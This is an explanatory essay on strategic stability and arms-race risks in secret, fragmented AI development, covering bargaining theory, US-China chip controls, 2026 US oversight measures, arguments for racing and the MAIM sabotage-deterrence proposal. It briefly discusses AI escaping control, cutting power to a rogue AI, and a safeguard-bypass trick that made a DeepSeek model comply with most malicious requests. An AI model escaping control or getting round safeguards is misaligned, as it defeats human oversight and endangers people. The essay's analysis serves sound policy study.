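# Strategic stability and arms races when advanced AI is developed in secret and by many rivals

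## What strategic stability means and what is hidden in AI development

In nuclear strategy, strategic stability means that no rival has a strong reason to strike first or to build up arms faster. Analysts now apply the term to artificial intelligence. Several companies in the United States and China are building AI systems that could shift power between states. Few common rules bind these companies, and no company can see clearly how far the others have progressed. Political scientists and AI researchers disagree about whether this raises the risk of war, a reckless race, or a bad decision by a misinformed government.

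AI development is opaque when rivals, governments or the public cannot reliably observe its progress, methods or safety. It is fragmented when separate projects pursue it with no common rules or authority. In the RAND collection *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps describes development that is both opaque and fragmented as a patchwork of "almost-AGIs" that fail unpredictably and that nobody outside can inspect. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that does most mental work at least as well as people. Kreps thinks the long, murky period before AGI is more dangerous than its arrival, so a fast and visible advance might be safer than a slow and hidden one. Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher with a chapter in the same collection, thinks speed is itself the danger because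 hurried developers cut corners.

### Crises and arms races

Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, lists three common senses of "stability", ranging from the absence of reasons to use or add nuclear weapons to a world of harmonious relations. He complains that, as a result, people who argue about missile defence often talk past each other. Only the first, narrowest sense is precise enough to be useful here, and it has two parts.

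Crisis stability means that in a confrontation, neither side gains by attacking first. The economist Thomas Schelling, who set out the theory at length in 1960, observed that in a severe crisis the fear of being hit first can become a reason to hit first, even when nobody wanted the war. Soviet planning in the 1960s illustrates this danger. Acton recounts that Soviet war plans relied exclusively on pre-empting an American attack, not least because Moscow was convinced that Washington planned to do the same.

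Arms-race stability means that neither side gains by speeding up its build-up in peacetime. The Soviet premier, Nikita Khrushchev, was content with a small force of long-range nuclear weapons until 1962, when he learned that the United States had examined a first-strike plan during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. This seems to have been part of why he sent missiles to Cuba and approved a large build-up of long-range forces. In 1972 the two governments agreed on a partial remedy, a treaty limiting missile defences. According to its preamble, quoted in Russia in Global Affairs, such limits would help to curb the race in offensive weapons.

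Acton treats the two parts as one phenomenon at different speeds. A state that fears a first strike can launch within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. AI might compress this range of timescales. If a lead of a few months could settle the contest, a peacetime build-up would become as urgent as a crisis.

Political quarrels, more than weapons, cause wars, as Acton grants, but once relations are bad, it is better if nobody feels pressed to move early. In the nuclear case, that pressure eased when each side could absorb an attack and still destroy the attacker. The essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* traces how this idea of mutual vulnerability became the standard for judging nuclear policy, and how analysts have since applied it to cyber weapons and AI. The concept does not necessarily fit these newer areas.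 Acton notes that some Chinese scholars doubt it fits even the nuclear relationship between Beijing and Washington, because it presupposes a balance that the two do not have.

### Why rational states sometimes fight

A state that arms itself to feel safer often makes its neighbour feel less safe. Political scientists call this the security dilemma. It is most severe when states cannot tell defensive preparations from offensive ones, since each side then assumes the worst and responds in kind. Kreps thinks AI worsens the dilemma because rivals can see and count missiles and their deployments, while progress in AI is hidden in datasets, proprietary code and private clusters of chips.

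The dilemma explains arms races better than it explains wars. War harms both sides, so it is puzzling that two frightened states would fight rather than strike a deal. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) focuses on this puzzle and shows that, under very broad conditions, there is a deal both sides prefer to fighting.

For example, two states might dispute something worth 100, where the stronger would win a war with probability 0.8 and a war would cost each side 10. Fighting is then worth 70 to the stronger state (80 less 10) and 10 to the weaker one (20 less 10), so both do better with any division that gives the stronger state between 70 and 90. In general, if the first state wins with probability *p* and war costs the two states *a* and *b* as shares of the prize, both prefer any settlement that gives the first state a share between *p* − *a* and *p* + *b*. The width of this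 range is *a* + *b*, so such settlements exist whenever war costs either side anything.

Fearon found essentially two reasons why rational leaders might still miss it. (A third, that some prizes cannot be divided, he thought logically possible but weak, because states can usually trade one issue against another.)

One reason is that states have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Suppose war would do either 10 or 2 units of damage to the weaker state, and only its own leaders know which. It would concede up to 90 to avoid war if the damage is 10, but no more than 82 if the damage is 2. The stronger state can demand 82 and be sure of peace, or demand 90 and risk a war that would be worth 70 to it. If it thinks the higher damage is 70 percent likely, demanding 90 is worth 84 on average (0.7 × 90 plus 0.3 × 70). That is more than 82, so it demands 90 and accepts a 30 percent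 risk of a war that both sides would have preferred to avoid.

Asking does not help much, because a state will claim to be tough if doing so could win it concessions. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned Germany's ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The German foreign secretary had already told his ambassador in London to expect "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and Berlin discounted the warning. States also have reasons to look weaker than they are. Before the war of 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain that they could beat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at fifty-fifty provided Japan attacked at once. Japan had good reason to keep that estimate secret. A state's claims become believable only when it backs them with actions that a bluffer would not take, such as mobilising troops, and those actions carry risks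 of their own.

AI development is full of private information of this sort. An essay on the forum LessWrong, *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, applies Fearon's argument directly. Satellite images allow a fair estimate of a rival's data centres, but they show little of the algorithms running inside or of what the resulting AI can do, and outsiders' knowledge falls further behind as developers keep their best models in-house for longer. Publicly releasing a model is a fairly costly signal, since anyone can then test it, but it proves only the minimum that a developer's AI can do. The essay also questions whether openness always reduces tension, since a government that learned more about a rival's programme might become more alarmed. That seems right, so openness cannot be a remedy on its own.

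Fearon's other reason is the commitment problem. Suppose two states have even odds of winning a war today, but one has an AI project that will raise its odds to 95 in 100. The prize is worth 100, and war again costs each side 10. Fighting now is worth 40 to the declining state. If it waits, fighting will be worth less than nothing (5 less 10), and its rival can demand the whole prize. The rising state would gladly promise moderation, since an attack now would hurt it too, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it has risen. The problem is smaller when growth is slower. If the rising state's odds reach only 55 in 100, fighting later is still worth 35 to the declining state, and concessions today can cover the difference.

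An attack launched for this reason is preventive, meaning that it aims to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. A preemptive attack targets a rival thought to be about to strike. Fearon argues that a rival's growth in power does not by itself explain preventive war. The two sides could in principle bargain over that growth, but the bargain fails because nobody can enforce it.

Very advanced AI could threaten strategic stability more than most technologies do. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, and some writers expect it to follow quickly once AI systems do most of the work of improving AI. A state that had it alone might gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to impose its will on all rivals. Its treaty partners could not then punish it for breaking its word. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*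 estimates a greater than one-half chance that a country developing superintelligence alone would gain this advantage.

That number is a judgement with no calculation behind it, and there are serious reasons to doubt it. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, Fearon himself argues that even AGI would not let one state disarm a well-prepared nuclear rival or build a perfect shield against it, because defenders have cheap countermeasures such as decoys and nobody could rehearse the attack. In the model's terms, he doubts that the odds will ever move to 95. Another contributor, Karl Mueller, replies in effect that beliefs about the odds matter as much as the odds themselves. A leader who wrongly expects a rival to become invincible faces the same temptation as one who is right. Hidden development makes this error easier to make, so the two causes of war reinforce each other.

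### Who is building it

Companies, not states, run the leading frontier projects, which build the most capable AI of their time. As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models come from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Chinese developers are some months behind. Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, names DeepSeek, Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Seed among them, and attributes the American lead mainly to better access to computing power, an advantage that China is determined to erase. The best models that anyone can download and run are Chinese. American analysts can therefore examine these Chinese models more closely than Chinese analysts can examine the best American ones, although a Chinese company could keep a better model private.

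The public ranking is incomplete because the leading companies hold stronger models that they have not released. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos Preview, which could find more than ten thousand weaknesses in supposedly secure networks. By June, Goldstein reports, AI models were producing 80 percent of Anthropic's code. A company can therefore keep a model private for as long as it likes while using it to speed up work on the next one, so the gap between rival projects could be larger or smaller than the gap between their released models.

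Governments still treat AI development as a contest between states. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, quote President Trump's declaration that whoever wins AI wins, and a congressional commission's 2024 recommendation for a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project. They also judge that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. The mixture of private projects and national ambitions creates a risk of misinterpretation. If a company times a launch to beat a domestic competitor, a foreign ministry may read it as a move by the state. Kreps expects this kind of decentralised development to weaken signalling between governments, and fears escalation that no government chose.

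### Secret from whom, and on purpose or not

"Secret" can mean three different things here, and they do not go together as neatly as one might expect.

Secrecy from rivals covers a project's methods, its plans and the true ability of its best system. This kind of secrecy matters most for Fearon's argument, and it is easy to attempt. Anthropic wrote in a June 2026 report, which Goldstein quotes, that "training runs are far easier to conceal than missile silos". It is less clear whether the concealment works. In 2025, Brundage cited RAND experts who thought the leading companies were years away from reliably stopping skilled state hackers. A later section covers how well outsiders estimate a project's progress.

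Developers may also keep secrets from their own government. A government that cannot see into its domestic projects can neither restrain them nor truthfully reassure other countries about them. When the public is kept in the dark, voters, journalists and independent scientists cannot correct an official picture that they never see. Rivals, the government and the public may know different amounts about the same project. Goldstein mentions reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers inside the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence service, to work on offensive cyber operations. Part of the government may therefore know a company's best models intimately while the public knows almost nothing about them. If Brundage's experts were right, a foreign intelligence service might also know more than the American public.

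Some of what rivals cannot see is hidden deliberately. The Soviet Union reportedly flew the same fighter planes over its parades more than once so that observers would count too many. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, but its neighbours act as if it does. Such ambiguity can deter, because the rival has to allow for the worst case while the owner keeps its options open. But it is not always calming. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* points out that Schelling, a leading theorist of stability, also advised American leaders to use uncertainty and risk to coerce, and that this aim conflicts with stability.

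Ignorance differs from deliberate ambiguity, which requires that someone knows the truth and could reveal it. With advanced AI, often nobody does. Rendall and colleagues describe present assessments of AI capabilities as imprecise and frequently off target, so different parties will probably reach different views of how AI affects the balance of power. Fearon had already set this case apart from private information, arguing that two analysts with the same facts can still disagree about who would win when the world is complicated enough. A government could publish everything it knows about a model and still leave its rivals guessing, because the model's own developers are guessing. Better measurement would help more than openness, which would only leave all parties equally uncertain.

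### What Washington can see and demand

The US government depends mostly on companies' consent to see what American AI projects are doing. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, an office in the Commerce Department, tests frontier models before release when companies offer them. OpenAI and Anthropic have offered theirs since 2024, according to the James Madison Institute, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026.

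President Trump built on this with an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on June 2, 2026. According to a summary by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury, working with the NSA and the federal cybersecurity agency, 60 days to develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations, and a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The agencies then had to design a framework under which developers may, but need not, give the government early access to such a model for up to 30 days. Section 3(c) disclaims any mandatory licensing. NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* observes that the same section still supplies the main thing a licensing system would need, a government test of when a model has become dangerous. An article in Just Security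 argues that the disclaimer was hardly a concession, because the president could not lawfully have required licences without a statute.

Ten days later, on June 12, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security concerns that it did not define. Anthropic had to take both models off the market until July 1. The department used export control law, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026). On June 26, OpenAI confirmed that under government pressure it would offer its new GPT-5.6 models at first only to customers the government had vetted. RANE's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) records that the company said it did not want this to become the long-term default. Lee's *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*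 (2026) and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) both conclude that the US now has a de facto licensing system, and the latter describes the arrangement as voluntary in name only. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a run of case-by-case interventions without clear rules.

The White House framework for testing AI models is itself secret. The administration finished it by the August 1 deadline but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start to use it, Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done*. In September, a coalition from left and right called for its publication. By then the big companies had read it and most open-source developers had not, according to Stan (2026) in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*. CBS News' *White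 House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported that month that the text was still unpublished, and The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (November 2026) found no change in early November.

Judging by what is public, the order has two gaps. First, it ties access to a coming release, so a model that a company uses only internally appears to fall outside it, unless the unpublished framework covers that case. Second, a secret rule cannot reassure a foreign rival. Beijing can see that Washington holds models back, but cannot tell whether it does so out of caution or to keep a weapon for itself.

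Frontier AI is partly regulated. Besides the American measures, developers have duties under the European Union's AI Act, California law and China's rules for public chatbots. But no single rule binds all the rivals, and no authority could check whether they complied with one.

### Four positions

People who accept most of this still disagree about what to do. Some want the United States and its allies to reach superintelligence first and keep a safe lead, because they would not trust a rival's promises once that rival had a decisive advantage. Others want the great powers to deter one another from attempting a breakout (a sudden or secret advance that upsets the balance) by threatening to sabotage any project that tries. A third group wants developers and states to hold back, by agreement if possible and alone if necessary, because nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligence and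 the winner of a race could lose as much as everyone else. Sceptics deny that there is a race to superintelligence and think that believing in one is the most likely way to start it.

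## The case for winning the race and keeping a lead

Most people who want the United States to win the race do not like races. They think that one has started, or soon will, and that the worst outcomes come from losing it or winning it narrowly. They argue that advanced AI may decide the balance of power and that a rival will build it whatever anyone else does, so a country that holds back alone gives its rival the lead. They also argue that a country with a large lead can use some of it to work on safety, and can bargain from strength over later agreements.

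### Aschenbrenner's argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of this case in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his 165-page essay *Situational Awareness*. OpenAI had fired him, and he responded by founding a fund to invest in AGI, according to The New Atlantis article *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*.

His main example for the first step is the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but an American-led coalition destroyed that army in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes this to a technological lead of 20 to 30 years. He then supposes that billions of automated scientists could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. At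 ten times the normal pace, a lead of two or three years would equal the 20 to 30 year gap that Iraq faced.

The argument depends heavily on that multiplication. If AI sped up military technology only threefold, a two-year lead would be worth six years of ordinary progress, and a large, well-armed rival could probably tolerate that gap. The speedup could be limited because even very clever scientists have to wait for tests and factories. Aschenbrenner grants that such delays could slow progress, but he thinks a decisive advantage doesn't require godlike inventions. He even expects the leader to be able to destroy a rival's nuclear deterrent, which Fearon disputes.

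On the second step, he warned against underestimating China. Chinese models in 2024 were at best comparable to second-tier American ones, but he thought China could catch up by building faster and stealing algorithms. In a decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total, and he expected power to limit the largest data centres more than chips would. Inefficient chip factories would not stop China either, since fabrication made up less than 5 percent of the cost of an Nvidia processor. American companies guarded their algorithms so badly that he thought Chinese spies could take them.

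Aschenbrenner thinks that an agreement to slow down together would collapse because breakout would be too easy. In the 1980s the superpowers could cut their arsenals safely because each kept thousands of warheads, so a side that cheated by building more would still face destruction. An agreement to keep no warheads at all would be fragile, because the first side to cheat would have a monopoly. He considers a halt to AI fragile in the same way. If a lead of a few months is decisive, a side could gain a decisive advantage by cheating for a few months. This is Fearon's commitment problem again, and its severity depends on how decisive the lead is and how hard it is to detect cheating.

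Lastly, Aschenbrenner expects AI systems smarter than people to be so hard to control that developers may have to pause for, say, six months in the middle of the fastest advance. A country with a 24-month lead could do this and still be 18 months ahead, but one with a two-month lead would end up four months behind, so it would almost certainly not pause. In his account, once the United States was clearly going to win, it would offer China a deal, promising not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits in return for safety rules and limits on the spread of dangerous weapons. His precedent is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which the United States offered help with peaceful nuclear technology and backed the rules with its military power.

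The deal looks like the weakest part of the case, because it runs into the commitment problem too. A Chinese leader who doubted the American promise might prefer to act before the United States had won. Aschenbrenner acknowledges that the incentives for first strikes would at first be "tremendous", and he wants the deal partly to head off last-ditch sabotage. But he would make the offer only when the outcome was clear, and the temptation to strike comes earlier. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing will not accept any deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He wants Washington to threaten to throttle trade to secure a slowdown that binds both sides.

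The argument also depends on a government that acts to protect the lead. *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, a review of Aschenbrenner's dated forecasts, finds them more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. He expected Washington to treat AI as a security matter and clamp down, but it made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

### Two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from May, makes a more moderate case. Anthropic thinks the word "race" is misleading because it suggests a finish line after which one side has won for good. The paper describes a continuing contest over who builds the best models, who puts them to use at home, who sells them to the rest of the world, and who stays politically stable while the economy changes. It ranks model quality first among these.

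This version of the first step does not need a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic argues that a state can deploy a new AI capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drone swarms, within weeks. Its example is its own withheld model, Mythos Preview. With access to it, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese developer had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to break further into American infrastructure. Anthropic also worries that AI could let authoritarian rulers watch and punish their populations without the large numbers of people this has always required.

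In Anthropic's first scenario, Washington tightens its chip controls, stops Chinese companies from copying American models and speeds up the use of AI in democracies. By 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead, and the lead is growing. China cannot match that year's American models until 2029 or 2030. Its AI companies sell to few countries outside a narrow group of autocracies, and Washington has the leverage to draw Beijing into talks on AI safety.

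In the second scenario, Washington leaves the gaps in its controls open or loosens the controls further, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. Beijing makes up the difference by adopting AI faster in its economy and armed forces, and Huawei and Alibaba sell cheap, good-enough systems across poorer countries.

In effect, the paper compares a much larger lead with the status quo rather than with a Chinese victory. The gap in its second scenario is about the size of the one in May 2026, when Anthropic put American models at least several months ahead. One reason to dislike the status quo is that close competition makes AI less safe, because companies rush out their models and governments hesitate to regulate. Anthropic adds that by 2025 only three of 13 top Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent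 of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8 percent for American models.

Anthropic recommends three policies for reaching the first scenario. The US government should close loopholes in its controls on chips and chipmaking equipment. It should punish and obstruct unauthorised distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. And it should promote exports of American AI so that Chinese suppliers find fewer customers.

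Anthropic shows no calculation behind the 12 to 24 months. It also leaves out futures in which its policies work and things still go badly. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to provide one. Anthropic addresses China's reaction in only one sentence of its first scenario, where it describes the American advantage as a powerful deterrent to aggression. That may be true once the United States has a lead, but it is less obviously true during the years spent building one.

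### How chip controls are meant to preserve the lead

Anthropic's head of national security, Tarun Chhabra, told a Senate subcommittee that access to advanced chips and the tools for making them is the most important factor Washington can control. Chhabra (2025) argues in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* that China has most of the other resources it needs. It has many talented researchers, and in 2024 it added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity, over ten times what the United States added.

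The United States restricts sales of the best AI chips to China, and it and its allies restrict sales of the machines that make them. The crucial machine etches circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes it, and China cannot legally buy it. Without it, Chinese factories struggle to produce advanced chips in quantity. Chhabra estimated that the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as the best Chinese ones, and that perhaps a hundred times as many were produced. Anthropic cites an analysis in which Huawei's chips provide 4 percent as much total computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

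Anthropic expects an advantage in computing power to compound. A developer with more computing power can run more experiments and so find better algorithms, which get more out of every chip. As AI systems take over more of the research, the developer can also use its computing power to run more of them as researchers.

America is currently losing some of its advantage to China. American law covers the sale of chips but not their remote use, so Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models in data centres in Southeast Asia. Smugglers also bring chips into China. American prosecutors have charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion there. Anthropic also accuses Chinese developers of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect its models' answers for distillation. Even perfect chip controls would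 protect only part of the lead if Aschenbrenner was right that better algorithms account for at least half of AI progress.

Many critics object that export controls backfire, because a country that cannot buy chips abroad has good reason to build its own industry and to fear whoever cut it off. Anthropic replies that China had already decided to build its own industry. Beijing launched its Made in China 2025 strategy and its national chip fund years before the controls, and the spending has not closed the gap. Chhabra describes a standing policy of making China independent of foreign inputs while the rest of the world comes to depend on Chinese products. Anthropic also quotes an executive at a large Chinese cloud company, who called the impact of supplying American chips "huge, really huge" and dismissed the idea that imports would slow the drive for self-sufficiency.

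This is a decent reply about self-sufficiency, though a country can want its own chips and still try harder once it has no alternative. But it does not address the fear. Washington can hardly reassure Beijing while American companies publicly plan to keep China one to two years behind in a technology that both governments think could shift the balance of power. The better the controls work, the more China resembles the declining state in Fearon's example, which does better by fighting now than by waiting. Taiwan makes this worse because it produces most of the best chips. Aschenbrenner compares the situation to a 1960 in which most of the world's uranium lay in Berlin. As long as China can buy Taiwan's chips, it has a reason to avoid a war that would cut off its supply, and the controls weaken that reason.

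### "Whoever wins AI wins"

President Trump holds a simpler version of the view. When a reporter in Ireland asked him on September 13, 2026, whether the industry should slow down, he answered that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way "because whoever wins AI wins" (*US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait*, 2026). He also suggested that winning would help to address the risks (AsiaOne, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026). In July he had told CNBC that AI needs some guard rails, "but you want to do as little as possible" (quoted in Prokerala, *Trump says US must win AI race*, 2026).

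The administration gives its fuller reasoning on a government website, *President Trump's SI Strategy and Action Plan*, which says that whoever has the largest "SI ecosystem" will set global standards and reap the economic and security benefits. This argument is more about market share than superintelligence, but the wording obscures this. On September 29 Trump made "Super Intelligence" the government's preferred term for AI in official documents, as Compton (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*. The website's phrase "global dominance in super intelligence" therefore refers to AI in general. Another official page, *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives*, applies the new label even to orders from 2025. In October Trump added a four-member "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal AI efforts, according to Gulf News' *Trump unveils 'Super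 Intelligence Force' as US races ahead in AI* (2026). A Chinese official who didn't know about the renaming could easily conclude that Washington had launched a programme to build superintelligence first.

Trump keeps the first three steps of the argument and nearly drops the last. He has named no point at which the United States would use its lead for safety, although his Commerce Department did force Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. He also leaves AI development to companies, whereas Aschenbrenner wanted the government to take over the leading AI developers and the congressional commission of 2024 wanted a new Manhattan Project. A government that wants the largest AI ecosystem has a reason to sell chips widely, which is hard to reconcile with export controls. Chhabra's solution is to sell the world American chips, models and data centres as a package, but keep all three out of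 China's AI industry.

### Spending the lead

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants both a lead and a slowdown. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Its November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says the size of the risk depends heavily on the choices of the people who build AI and the societies that govern it. If so, it matters both who is ahead and whether they are careful, which supports both of his aims.

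Chip controls and measures against copying lengthen the lead, and pacing uses it up. A lead over China does not by itself make companies careful, because American companies also race one another, and a company two years ahead of DeepSeek might be only weeks ahead of a competitor in California. Amodei therefore wants developers in democratic countries to agree on common limits, with government help where competition law gets in the way. He also wants democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian states, as far as they can check compliance.

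The American lead leaves little time for a slowdown, however. Amodei thinks that an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger, and that a coordinated strategy would not sacrifice the lead. But a year or two is the entire lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028, and far more than the several months it estimated in May. Either the lead has to grow first or China has to slow down as well. Slower American progress would itself slow China a little, because Chinese developers who depend on copying American models would have less to copy.

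Critics attack the plan from both sides. Leavy (2026) sides with Trump in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepts that a commercial race is dangerous but does not want AI companies to police themselves. He points out that Anthropic is winning that race and is about to sell shares to the public. A rule that slows everyone down tends to protect whoever is in front, and restrictions on Chinese competitors protect Anthropic's sales. Aschenbrenner's investment fund gave him a stake too. These interests are a good reason to want outside evidence for figures like the 12 to 24 months, though they don't make the argument wrong.

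### Speed as a route to clarity

Kreps has a separate argument for moving fast that does not depend on which country reaches AGI first. From 1945 to 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other's capabilities and intentions, and they went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. She expects the years before AGI to be similar, and the longer they last, the more chances governments have to guess wrong. In 2025 she assumed that full AGI was still 15 to 30 years away, so it seemed that moving faster could shorten the dangerous period by a lot.

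She also expects AGI to reduce the uncertainty. Leaders could use it to forecast how a rival would interpret a blockade, or how sanctions would hurt their own economy. Governments and companies would build their own systems but test them under shared protocols, so that their forecasts might converge even if their interests differed.

For this to work, progress has to be visible as well as fast. Kreps assumes that the main governments can observe signs such as test results and the scale of training, and she suggests tracking computing power and energy use. But she concedes that a state that opens up while its rival hides may lose out, and racing in secret would leave everyone just as confused. Rivals also have to recognise AGI when it arrives, and the situation then has to stabilise. If superintelligence follows soon afterwards, a second period of uncertainty begins, with more at stake. Governments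 also have to believe the forecasts, but a state that would bluff to an ambassador has the same reason to feed false assumptions into a shared simulation.

Finally, hurrying must not make each year much more dangerous. In an invented example, a murky period that lasts 20 years, with a 1 percent risk of war each year, carries a total risk of about 18 percent. Cutting the period to five years lowers that total only if the yearly risk stays below about 4 percent.

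Brundage, in the same volume, gives reasons to think haste would sharply raise the yearly risk. Developers used to hold some finished models back for many months, but by 2025 outside testers typically had between a few days and a few weeks to test a model. The three leading companies' policies allow them to relax their safeguards if competitors do. Opposing automated military systems could react to each other so quickly that a war would be under way before any leader understood why. A government that thought a rival was weeks from neutralising its nuclear deterrent might feel it had to strike with whatever information it had.

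The two also disagree about timing. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. If he is even roughly right, there is no long murky period left to shorten. Amodei reports that AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. His report fits Brundage's timetable much better than the one Kreps assumed.

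The Cold War supports her argument less than it first seems to. Brundage notes that the superpowers reached a fairly stable balance only after long work on ideas such as mutually assured destruction, and after their diplomats and soldiers had learned to talk to each other. They set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. Nuclear weapons developed faster than the means of managing them, and if they had developed faster still, the superpowers would have had even less time to learn.

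## The case for deterring a breakout by threat of sabotage

A country that is losing a race to superintelligence has a strong reason to sabotage the leader before it wins. Aschenbrenner treats this as a hazard on the way to an American victory, while *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025) bases a strategy of deterrence on it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers. They argued that no great power would let a rival build a superintelligence alone, and that a government that understands this will not try. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), echoing mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after absorbing a first strike.

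### Why a state would expect sabotage

The argument starts with a state whose rival is about to have superintelligence. If the rival keeps control of its AI, it gains superhuman scientists and engineers who can design weapons faster than anyone else can counter them, perhaps including a way around nuclear deterrence. If the rival loses control, the AI endangers everyone, including the rival's allies. Either outcome could destroy the threatened state, so it doesn't need to know which is more likely. It also can't rely on the rival's promises. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, that American assurances of peaceful use would not reassure Russia. Aschenbrenner concludes from this commitment problem that the right side has to win, while Hendrycks concludes that the other states will stop anyone from winning.

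Proponents of deterrence most fear an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people and each generation designs the next. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney doubt that either great power could gain a decisive advantage when the two are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a recursion could turn a gap of months into one that the trailing side never closes.

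Sabotage also has to be feasible. Frontier projects need billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to bury easily, and burying them would not keep out a hacker or a disloyal employee. Most developers guard their systems poorly, and the supply chains for the best chips are fragile enough for a powerful state to block for months or years. A project that tried to protect itself against all of this would spend money and lose time against less careful competitors.

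Sabotaging a data centre by cutting its power may be harder than it sounds. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) studied how American authorities could cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped control. They mention two recent events in which data centres lost their grid connection and kept running on their own backup power. A foreign saboteur would also have to deal with backup generators, though unlike those authorities it would not have to worry about American courts.

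If the argument holds, a government planning a bid for dominance should expect its rivals to cripple the project before it is finished. It would spend heavily and alarm other states but gain nothing, so it does better to hold back. Hendrycks and colleagues intend this both as a forecast of how states will behave anyway and as advice on making the resulting standoff more orderly. They say they are not calling for an attack on anyone.

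### From spying to open attack

The threat has several levels. The first is spying on each other's projects, which states already do. The second is covert sabotage, for instance by hackers or insiders who spoil a training run. The higher levels are open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and Khoja expect the lower levels to work partly as messages. A state that suffers a small attack learns that it has crossed a line and that its rival is serious, while it still has time to back down.

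The proposal includes several measures to keep the standoff from sliding into war. Governments should say which activities would provoke them, especially a recursion, so that ordinary AI services don't become targets. They should build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos, so that an attack would kill fewer people. They should not fortify their projects in ways that look like preparation for a breakout. They should also let one another inspect their projects, which AI systems could help with, and use technical checks on where chips are, so that no government has to decide on an attack from spies' reports alone.

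The advice against fortifying is awkward because most people who work on AI security want much more security. Delaney argues in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that anyone who prefers this standoff to an American race should not want companies to reach "level 5" security, the grade meant to withstand the most capable state hackers. Yet the strategy also calls for companies to keep dangerous AI away from terrorists. When CAIS AF, the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm, proposed the strategy to the US government, its three pillars were deterrence, competitiveness and nonproliferation. A company would have to keep criminals out while remaining vulnerable to Chinese intelligence. That is possible as long as criminals are much worse at hacking than states, but Hendrycks and colleagues themselves expect AI to enable many more people to hack well.

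### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

At the lower levels of MAIM, a state threatens only one project, whereas under MAD each side threatens the other's whole society. The smaller threat is easier to believe, since a government might well order a cyberattack even if it would never follow it with a nuclear strike, but the target also has less to fear.

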